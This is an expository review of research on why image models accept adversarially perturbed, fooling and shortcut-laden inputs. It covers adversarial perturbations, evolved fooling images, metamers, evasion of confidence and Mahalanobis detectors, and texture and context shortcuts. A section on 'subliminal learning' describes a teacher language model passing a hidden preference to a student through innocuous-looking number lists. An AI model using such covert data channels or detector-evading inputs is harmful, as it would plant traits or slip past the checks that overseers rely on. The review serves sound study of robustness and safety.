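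Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on those pictures and labels classified real digits with 91% accuracy. He concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them.

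Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this restates their own hypothesis. If one network labels green pictures "frog", another network trained on those labels can learn to associate green with frogs, but the association helps on real photographs only if frogs in them tend to be green.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples for which this account fails. He searched for changes that misled one network but left ten similar networks unaffected. The changes misled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Changes made by the usual method misled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his pictures, accuracy on real photographs was only 2.5%. His changes exploited quirks of a single network and contained nothing useful about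 cats or birds.

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile patterns. The pictures are almost entirely black or white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand very large changes to these pictures, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every picture after a shift of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training early gave a robust network.

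Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They argue that fixing quirks will not be enough as long as networks also rely on useful but fragile patterns, and they say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features.

How much each cause contributes seems to depend on the size of the change. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and checked whether the altered pictures also affected four copies trained from different random starting points. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples had almost no effect on the copies, which suggests that those examples relied on quirks of the attacked network. With changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect on the copies.

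Another objection is that non-robust features may not be as useful as the word "useful" suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used several training methods to train networks on pictures containing only non-robust features. A network trained with labels kept about 65% of its usual accuracy. One that learned by restoring noisy pictures kept 14%, against 86% when it learned from robust features. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts, cues that work for one training task and little else. The comparison somewhat favors training with labels, because the features came from networks trained that way. Still, it counts against the idea that these features are a general part of what makes a cat look like a cat.

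The part of the original result about robust features has also weakened. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network trained on robust-feature pictures was only 2.0% accurate against changes of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for one with adversarial training. They found that the first network had gone back to using fragile patterns, even though its training pictures came from a robust model.

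Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by giving features directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated features at once, and the small overlaps add up to a large false signal for one of them. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so how much it contributes to vulnerability there is unknown.

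### Whether the altered picture is unusual to the network

Whether the altered picture is unusual depends on what "unusual" means. If it means rare in training, the answer also depends on which account is right. If the change contains real patterns, only the combination is rare, because the visible shape occurs in training pictures of birds and the invisible pattern occurs in training pictures of cats. Nakkiran's examples are rare in a stronger sense, because their patterns predict nothing about ordinary pictures.

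A model's output often shows little uncertainty when an altered image misleads it. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier made confident errors on such images, and their network for colour photographs gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Adversarial training cut the digit classifier's error rate on altered images to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Confidence also differs between networks for unrelated reasons. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, while standard ones are often at least 95% confident. A standard network can therefore be more confident in a wrong answer about an altered picture than a robust network is in a right answer about an ordinary one.

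An input that looks ordinary to people can still stand out in a model's activations. Gorton and Lewis studied the network ResNet18 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features. In ResNet18's last stage, ordinary photographs activated 126 features on average. Adversarial examples made by a search with many steps activated 351, but those made in a single step activated 128. This suggests that how far an example stands out inside the network depends on how it was made, although a count of active features is not a distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that altered images spread out along low-variance directions is consistent with this.

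An attacker can also target the activations directly. Ilyas and colleagues made control pictures that each looked like one photograph but had last-layer activations nearly matching those of another. A distance score computed at that layer would show little unusual about them. However, the researchers did not strictly limit how much they altered each picture, and matching activations is presumably harder with smaller alterations.

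None of these experiments tested whether the network represents an altered picture as strange. Encoding that someone has tampered with a picture does not help a classifier that learns only to name objects. A researcher might be able to use the extra active features to build a detector for altered pictures, but that would not mean the network itself uses them to tell altered pictures from real ones.

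### Whether people respond to the same patterns

People do not see a library when they look at the altered lion, but the alterations may still affect them slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used models adapted to match the first stages of human vision to make examples that misled many networks. When people had only a short time to look, the alterations influenced which class they chose. This is evidence that some of the patterns affect a first impression, but it doesn't show that the same pictures would mislead people who could look for longer. Examples selected to work on many networks are also probably the most likely to work on people.

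*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle alterations to images also bias people's choices. The bias is slight, whereas a network may confidently relabel an elephant as a clock. Every participant could see an elephant every time and their choices could still show a small bias over many trials. The result suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to the patterns, but not that they give them nearly as much weight as networks do.

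Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people adversarial images and asked which label a machine would give. People did better than chance on most of the images, and in the first experiment they actively rejected the machine's label for only 3 of 48. But many of these images were abstract patterns rather than slightly altered photographs, and people can guess a machine's label without seeing the object it names, as when someone guesses that a machine would label a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus.

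*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* interprets this evidence more sceptically. It finds that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by the short list of possible answers. When further experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. The guessing results are therefore weak evidence that people and networks perceive these images in the same way. The studies by Elsayed and Veerabadran are better evidence of a small overlap, because they measured an influence on people's own choices.

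### Number lists that pass on a preference

The closest counterpart in text involves training data rather than a single input. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list and trained a second model, the student, on what remained. When the animal was the owl, the student named it as its favourite about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of such data, and a person would find nothing in it about animals. Yet students of a teacher told to love cats sometimes answered with cat puns.

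The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. The instructed teacher behaves like the base model with a small adjustment to its weights. When a student starts from the same base weights and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights tend to shift in the same direction.

The number-list result resembles Wallace's experiment, in which a network learned to read digits from pictures of clothing. It differs from the main result on non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues also obtained when the new network had a different architecture. Their patterns carry information about photographs that any suitable network can use, whereas the number lists seem to carry information about one particular model. In that respect, the lists are more like Nakkiran's examples, which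 worked on one network and hardly any other.

Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and two small models with public weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is harder to say whether this explanation covers the GPT results.

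### How robust networks are now

Small perturbations were still an unsolved problem in 2026. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision. One of the most robust networks they examined classified 71.07% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. That figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed on pictures where the standard set of attacks failed.

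Adversarial training is responsible for much of the progress. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under a permitted change of 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. When the permitted change doubled to 16/255, accuracy fell to 14.2%. The training therefore helps a network withstand larger changes, but the network still responds to patterns that people ignore.

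The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures makes sense if some of the discarded patterns were useful. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical scans, where a doctor might reasonably hesitate to give up accuracy to resist an unlikely attack. But fragile patterns could also cause mistakes without an attacker, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) investigates whether they mislead networks on unaltered photographs.

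## Why do models accept images that people cannot recognise?

Small perturbations change a network's answer while people see the same picture. A picture can also lose everything people recognise while the network's answer stays the same or becomes more confident, as when a network labels static a lion. Nguyen and colleagues called such pictures fooling images. They had hoped that a search for high-confidence pictures would produce recognisable objects instead.

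### Evolving a picture to fit a label

Their algorithm stored the highest-scoring picture so far for each label. It repeatedly mutated a stored picture, ran the result through the network, and replaced the stored picture for any label on which the new one scored higher.

Nguyen and colleagues generated pictures in two ways. In the first, the algorithm mutated pixels independently, which produced static. In the second, it mutated a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition. The second method could have produced recognisable objects, because people had already used such formulas to breed pictures that both people and networks recognised.

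Both methods, static and regular patterns, produced pictures that looked nothing like digits, yet a network that reads handwritten digits classified them with a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, static mostly failed, but the regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in natural photographs.

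Many of the patterns contained a fragment of the object the network named. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many also repeated one element, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Real objects rarely have dozens of copies of the same part, so the drop suggests the network responded more to parts than to how they fit together.

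These fragments help explain why people can sometimes guess the network's label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that when people had 48 labels to choose from, they agreed with the network on only about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance. Pictures of static offered even fewer clues, and when people had to pick which of three matched a label, they did no better than chance on any of them.

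### Newer networks and nearly blank pictures

Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet results came from AlexNet, which is now an old network. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks. With the original search budget, static reached a median confidence of 26% on AlexNet, 29% on the convolutional network ResNet-50, and 95% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the most modern of the three.

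Gupta and colleagues also found that networks can confidently label an image that is almost entirely black. They started from a black image, changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in a target label. After 50,000 attempts per label, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50, with 1.25% of the picture changed, and 99.6% for the transformer, with 3.6% changed. ResNet-50's mean confidence was only 79.5%, so the method failed for some labels.

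Networks that compare pictures instead of labelling them have the same weakness. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone. They added coloured dots to a white canvas to make it match one target out of 1,000. The dots changed less than 1% of the colour values on average, but the intended target ranked first 94.1% of the time for OpenCLIP and 85.8% for DINOv3. On average, OpenCLIP rated the dotted canvases closer to their captions than real photographs of the same objects were. The same number of randomly placed dots had almost no effect.

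One defence is to train a network on its fooling images, giving them a label of their own. Nguyen and colleagues found that this didn't help their digit network, even after 15 rounds of retraining on new fooling images. It did help their ImageNet network, whose median confidence in new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. *SPOOF* reports that retraining protected ResNet-50 from evolved static but not from sparse dots, though only the last layer was retrained, so this is a weak test of full retraining.

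### What a dividing line leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns what separates its classes, and doesn't need to learn what its inputs look like.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Training inputs from class A cluster around the point (−2, 0) and those from class B around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The vertical line *a* = 0 separates the classes almost perfectly. If the logits are −*a* for class A and *a* for class B, the classifier's probability for class B is

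p(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

The number *b* doesn't appear in the formula.

| Input (a, b) | Probability of B | Energy | Standard deviations from the average of class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a typical member of class B | 0.982 | −2.02 | 0 |
| (2, 50), far away but parallel to the line | 0.982 | −2.02 | 100 |
| (10, 0), far away from the line | above 0.999 | −10.00 | 16 |

The second input is nothing like the training data, but it has the same confidence and energy as a typical member of class B. The third is also far from the training data, but confidence and energy both rate it as more ordinary than the typical member (lower energy counts as less unusual). Only the distance score flags these two inputs, because it uses the average and spread of the training data, which the classifier did not need to separate the classes.

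A fooling image resembles the third input, since the search keeps pushing it further to one side of the line. A real network has curved boundaries and thousands of dimensions, so a picture can change in far more directions without affecting the answer. A generative model also estimates how probable the input itself is, so it could in principle discount its confident answer to a fooling image. This fits Golan and colleagues' finding that a generative model best predicted people's judgments of synthetic digits.

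### Excessive invariance

A network is invariant to a change if its result is the same before and after. Some invariance is necessary, because a dog is still a dog when it moves to the left. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe networks as too invariant when a change alters what a person sees but not what the network computes:

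G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

G is the network's output, or its activations at some layer, and o is a person's judgment. With a small perturbation, by contrast, G changes while o stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of numbers and uses only the first 1,000, the logits, to choose a label. They combined the logits from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one but had exactly the same logits as the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks of the time. A search on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, also found pictures that looked like one image but had nearly the same logits as another, so the weakness does not come from the reversible design.

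Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a few features predict the label well, using the others improves the objective only slightly. The researchers propose adding a penalty for leaving information about the label in the unused numbers. They prove that this works under certain assumptions about how the inputs change, but those assumptions may not hold in practice.

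### Pictures and sounds with matching activations

Reversible networks are rare, but researchers can look for the same invariances in almost any network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using an idea from the study of colour vision. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one.

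To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations that a natural picture produced at a chosen layer of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. They accepted the result only if the network gave it the same label as the original picture and the two images' activations matched much more closely than those of two random natural pictures. Each layer in these networks computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so a close match at one layer also produces a close match at every later layer.

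If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would still recognise the object in its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this with ten image networks in two experiments, in which 22 and 21 people sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them easily. People did worse on metamers from deeper layers and were close to chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks recognised their own metamers as well as they recognised the natural pictures.

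The result was similar for two networks that recognise speech. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and chose which of 793 words was spoken in the middle. They did much worse on metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise. Networks trained without labels showed the same decline, so labels cannot be the whole cause. Cross-entropy, the cause proposed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, is therefore probably only one of several.

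A late-layer metamer is extremely rare in training, but it is close to ordinary in the other senses of "unusual". The network's output is as certain as it was for the natural picture, and a distance score at the matched layer is almost the same for both images. Later layers receive almost the same activations in both cases, so they cannot represent the metamer as unusual either, except through small errors in the match. Activations in earlier layers can still differ, so a detector would have to use those.

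### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The other networks generally could not recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, although they had learned to recognise the same kinds of objects. Across 219 layers of the image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Many of a network's invariances therefore seem to be specific to that network and not required by the task.

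*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Its metamers from late layers of single networks, including a vision transformer, were still unrecognisable. Metamers that had to match several networks at once were easier to recognise, presumably because the networks don't share each other's quirks. The nearly blank pictures are also specific to one network. Those made for OpenCLIP retrieved the right target only 0.6% of the time on DINOv3, and 1.1% on another OpenCLIP model that uses a different patch size.

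People might also have quirks, but nobody can test for them because making metamers requires access to all of a system's activations. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap between people and models, since changes to training and architecture gave the networks fewer quirks. That result shows that a recognition system's quirks can be reduced, but it doesn't show that people have none.

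Adversarial training was one of the changes that made metamers easier for people to recognise, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. The benefit did not come from robustness alone, since among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. The two findings may be compatible because they concern different changes. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes by less than some limit, but a few small changes alter what the picture shows, such as a stroke that turns one digit into another. A network can become too insensitive to these changes while losing some of its stranger invariances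 to noise.

### Large changes that leave the answer alone

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual definition of an adversarial example. The change must be at least as large as some ε, and the model must keep its original, correct answer:

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

D is the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x′, f is the model's label and y is the correct label. On CIFAR-10, ε went up to 16, measured by the L2 norm. A change of 16 spread evenly across the picture would move every colour value by about 29% of its range. Ilyas and colleagues used a limit of 0.5, which is 32 times smaller than 16.

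ResNet-18 labelled 100% of the altered pictures correctly, with a confidence of about 1. This is partly because Borji kept only pictures whose label stayed the same. The method almost never failed to produce such a picture, which is more informative than the accuracy figure.

In a pilot study, five people chose among ten labels or "cannot tell". Borji also made a control version of each picture by adding random Gaussian noise of the same size as the alteration, to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

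| Minimum change (ε) | People, altered pictures | People, random noise of equal size | "Cannot tell", altered pictures | Judgments of altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 23 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 12 |

The pilot had only 260 judgments in total, and the 0.08 at the largest change is one correct answer out of 12. The drop from 0.85 is too large to be chance, but the exact values could easily be different in a larger study.

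The pilot shows that the network can still recognise altered pictures that people cannot. It doesn't show that the alterations are especially confusing to people, because people also failed on the pictures with random noise. Borji's evidence on that question comes from a second network, VGG-11, which was not used to make the pictures. At the largest change, VGG-11 was right on 48.5% of the altered pictures and 14.5% of the noisy ones. The alterations therefore left some of the original object recognisable, at least to another network. The rest of ResNet-18's success probably depends on patterns specific to it.

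This doesn't hold for every dataset. Borji tested photographs from ten ImageNet classes with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to captions. When the changes were largest, CLIP recognised 33% of the altered pictures and 61% of those with random noise, so the alterations did more damage than the noise. With handwritten digits, a second network still recognised 94% of the altered pictures, so people could probably read most of them too.

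### Which scores flag the altered pictures

Borji set each threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pictures. Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures at any size of change. This is nearly guaranteed, since both scores depend only on the logits and the method pushes the logits towards a confident correct answer. A calibration check, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, also showed no problem, because the model was confident and its answers matched the original labels.

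Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% of the altered pictures on ResNet-18, even at ε = 1, but only 70% of photographs of house numbers, which are a different kind of picture altogether. On a small vision transformer, it flagged only 43% of the altered pictures in one test with large changes, 50% in another, and 1% at ε = 1. Borji tested one small transformer, so the lower figures may not apply to transformers in general, but they show that a strange picture need not produce strange activations at the layer used to compute the score.

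The choice of distance also matters. A score that compares a picture's activations with those of the nearest training pictures by direction alone flagged none of the altered pictures on ResNet-18. Even Mahalanobis distance fails once someone optimises the pictures to evade it.

Resistance to small perturbations did not help. An adversarially trained network withstood 45% of ordinary attacks, but when pictures were altered for it by the largest amount, its answer stayed the same on all of them.

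### Do synthetic pictures matter?

People are unlikely to meet these pictures by accident, because someone has to search for them, often with thousands of queries to one particular network. The network also stops accepting most of the nearly blank pictures after mild compression or a small crop, which many pictures undergo before they reach a model.

Some of Feather and colleagues' own results support the objection. They found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers are and how accurate the network is on unusual pictures that people can recognise, such as line drawings and silhouettes. A network whose metamers are more recognisable to people is therefore not necessarily better at handling the unusual inputs it is likely to receive.

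Images that people cannot recognise reveal what a model ignores, which ordinary photographs tend to hide. In a photograph of a baseball, the red stitching and the round ball appear together, so a correct label doesn't show which of them the network needed. If the network also labels a picture with stitching and no ball "baseball", it didn't need the ball. It may then give the same label to some other object with red stitching, even if nobody designed that object to mislead it.

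Attackers also have a reason to search for such images. If a system filters or retrieves pictures with a fixed, publicly available network, they have a stable target, and their images need to fool only that network.

Models also accept some unrecognisable images that no one had to search for. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network was confident about random noise, and networks can confidently label some ordinary photographs from fragments too small for people to recognise. How often this causes mistakes in practice depends on how often the features a network relies on appear without the object, and tests on synthetic pictures cannot show that.

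## How do learned shortcuts decide what a model treats as ordinary?

Training rewards a network for correct labels, whichever cue produced them. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the cow does. A network that relies on grass treats a picture with grass as an ordinary picture of a cow, while a person would need to see a cow in it. Their judgments agree as long as cows and grass appear together.

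When a network learns to recognize cows by the grass around them, grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what people want the network to recognize. Unlike people, the network treats a cow without grass as an unusual example of a cow, and grass without a cow as an ordinary one.

### Ninety-five cows on grass

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows, 95 of them on grass, and 100 pictures of other animals, 5 of them on grass. A network could learn the rule "grass means cow".

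| Pictures | Answers from the grass rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 training pictures | Right for 95 cows and 95 other animals | 95% |
| 100 cows on a beach | "Not a cow" every time | 0% |
| 100 empty fields | "Cow" every time | 0% |

The network would also score about 95% on new test pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Its confidence would not reveal it either. Of the 100 training pictures with grass, 95 show cows, so a network that used only grass would learn to give "cow" a probability of 95% for an empty field and 5% for a cow on a beach. Both kinds of picture are rare in training, but the network would show little uncertainty about either.

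The ten exceptions in the training set might not correct the rule, because a large network can memorise ten pictures, reach 100% accuracy in training and still rely on grass to classify new pictures.

Neural networks can miss an object in an unusual setting, or report one that isn't there because the setting is typical of it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that fail to recognise cows at the beach, and one that may label green hills without any animals "a herd of grazing sheep". People also use context, and they recognise objects faster in expected places, but they do much better than networks when the context is missing.

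The same paper includes a small experiment on which cue a network learns. The training pictures showed stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, position, or number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer predicted the label. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture. Which cue a network learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because position would still predict the label.

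### Texture against shape

In photographs, an object's shape and surface texture nearly always match. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shapes and textures came from pictures that all four networks in the study had labelled correctly. Ten people saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories for it, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer.

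When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The training data help explain this, because a network can do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. One network in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, yet the correct label was among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the patch network on these pictures, its score fell to 10.0%. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures. The network's design stayed the same,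 so this is strong evidence that training plays a role.

Later models choose the shape more often. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that one version of ViT-22B (2023), a very large image model, chose it 87% of the time. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which chose the shape between 52.9% and 73.8% of the time when they had to pick from a list. Changing only the prompt could lower the share to 49% or raise it to 72%, so the cue a model uses depends partly on the prompt.

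These percentages are less informative than they look. The usual score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the original conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. People also disagreed about many of the textures, which may be part of the reason they chose the shape so consistently.

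Kim and colleagues built a new set with clearer shapes and textures, shown separately. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this set, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. The newer model families OpenCLIP and DINOv2 consistently preferred shape on the new set, whereas the original test found no significant preference in two of the three OpenCLIP models. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. People and the older networks did answer differently on the original pictures, but the networks may have been using something other than texture.

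A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily make a model more like a person. *FlexiViT* (2022) found that cutting pictures into larger patches raised a transformer's shape bias mainly by making it worse at recognising textures. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), a vision transformer chose the shape more often than a ResNet, but the ResNet's mistakes were more like people's overall.

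### Familiar objects in odd poses

Most photographs of a bus show it upright, so features of the upright view can also become cues. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made computer-generated images of 30 familiar objects, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a standard network at the time, correctly labelled 83.23% of the images when the objects were in common poses. When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, it correctly labelled only 3.09% of the images of the median object. A rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to change a correct answer.

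These numbers probably exaggerate the difference between the network and people. Alcorn and colleagues did not test people on the random images, and some of the objects looked small because they were far from the camera. The network was also less confident when it was wrong, with a median probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 when it was right, so low confidence would flag some of the failures.

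In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people and models on 147 images of 51 objects. For each image, the observer chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
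| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The researchers chose almost half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. This doesn't explain the whole gap in accuracy between people and the networks, since the five networks averaged only 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet got right, while people were still nearly perfect. People who saw an image for only 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks but made different mistakes. For example, the networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matchsticks, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

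Gemini's result shows that a model can handle these poses, though Google may have trained it on more of them. Later models still had trouble with orientation on harder tasks. In *Seeing Across Views* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy on questions about robot scenes fell by 18.73 points, to 37.68%, when the researchers turned most of the camera views upside down. Weaker models' accuracy barely fell, but it was already low.

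A model can also give the same wrong answer reliably. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart point. In its fast mode, Gemini gave the same answer on repeated attempts 96% of the time but was correct only 43% of the time. Most of its wrong answers were that the symbol pointed right. Asking the model again would therefore not reveal that the chart was difficult for it.

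Odd poses are a less clear example of shortcut learning than cows on grass. A network may fail to recognize an overturned bus because it relied on some feature of upright buses, or because it never learned what the underside of a bus looks like.

### A hospital as a sign of pneumonia

Shortcuts can be harder to notice in medicine, where the cue may mean nothing to the doctor reading the scan. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network correctly identified the hospital system for at least 99.95% of the X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH.

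The researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using a combined set of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They used AUROC to measure how well it distinguished X-rays with pneumonia from those without.

| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than either hospital's own score because knowing the hospital helps only when the test includes X-rays from both. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined set.

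Zech and colleagues also deliberately made pneumonia roughly ten times more common in one hospital's training X-rays than in the other's. The network trained on these X-rays did better on new X-rays with the same imbalance than a network trained on equal rates, but it had no such advantage on X-rays from Indiana. This makes it much more likely that the network was using the hospital as a cue, although the X-rays could also differ in other ways.

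Even scanners of the same model can leave cues that a network learns to use as a shortcut. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied scanners that use laser light and ultrasound to image blood vessels and other tissue. After they corrected the visible differences between two scanners, a network could still tell perfectly which one had made an image, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 even on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres. They then trained networks to detect an artery disease while varying how strongly the disease was correlated with one scanner. When the correlation was complete, the networks' answers depended only on the scanner, whereas with no correlation they were about equally accurate on both. A doctor would see nothing unusual in a sick patient's image coming from the scanner used for healthy patients, but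 a network trained with the complete correlation would classify that patient as healthy.

### Language and vision-language models

Recent vision-language models can describe a scene in detail but still take shortcuts when judging how its objects relate. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested this with computer-made scenes and true-or-false statements about them. In one scene, a cube looks too wide to pass between two other objects because it is nearer to the camera, covering 132 pixels while the gap covers 60. The cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not. All three answered correctly when they also had a map of the scene from above.

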